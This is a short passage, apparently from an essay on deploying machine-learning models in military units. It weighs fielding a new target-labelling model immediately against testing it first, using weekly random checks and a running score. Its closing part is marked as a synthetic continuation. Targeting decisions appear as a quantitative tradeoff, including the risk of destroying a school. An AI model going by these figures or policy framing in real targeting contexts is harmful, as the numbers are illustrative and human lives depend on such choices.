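Fielding the model at once is therefore better if the unit would discover a bad one within 18 weeks. With three random checks a week, the running score described earlier would take about 15 cases, or five weeks, to flag a bad model, and the unit would end up 65 labels ahead on average. If nobody checked for a year, the unit would end up 170 labels behind.

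The calculation treats all mistakes as equal, but the case for testing first is much stronger where a single early error could destroy a school. A unit can also run the new model beside the old one for a few weeks and act only on the old one's labels. This gives up some of the benefit of speed but avoids choosing targets with a model whose accuracy has not been measured. For less dangerous uses, a 30-day deadline can be a good policy, as long as the people who check the model in the field are in place the day it arrives.
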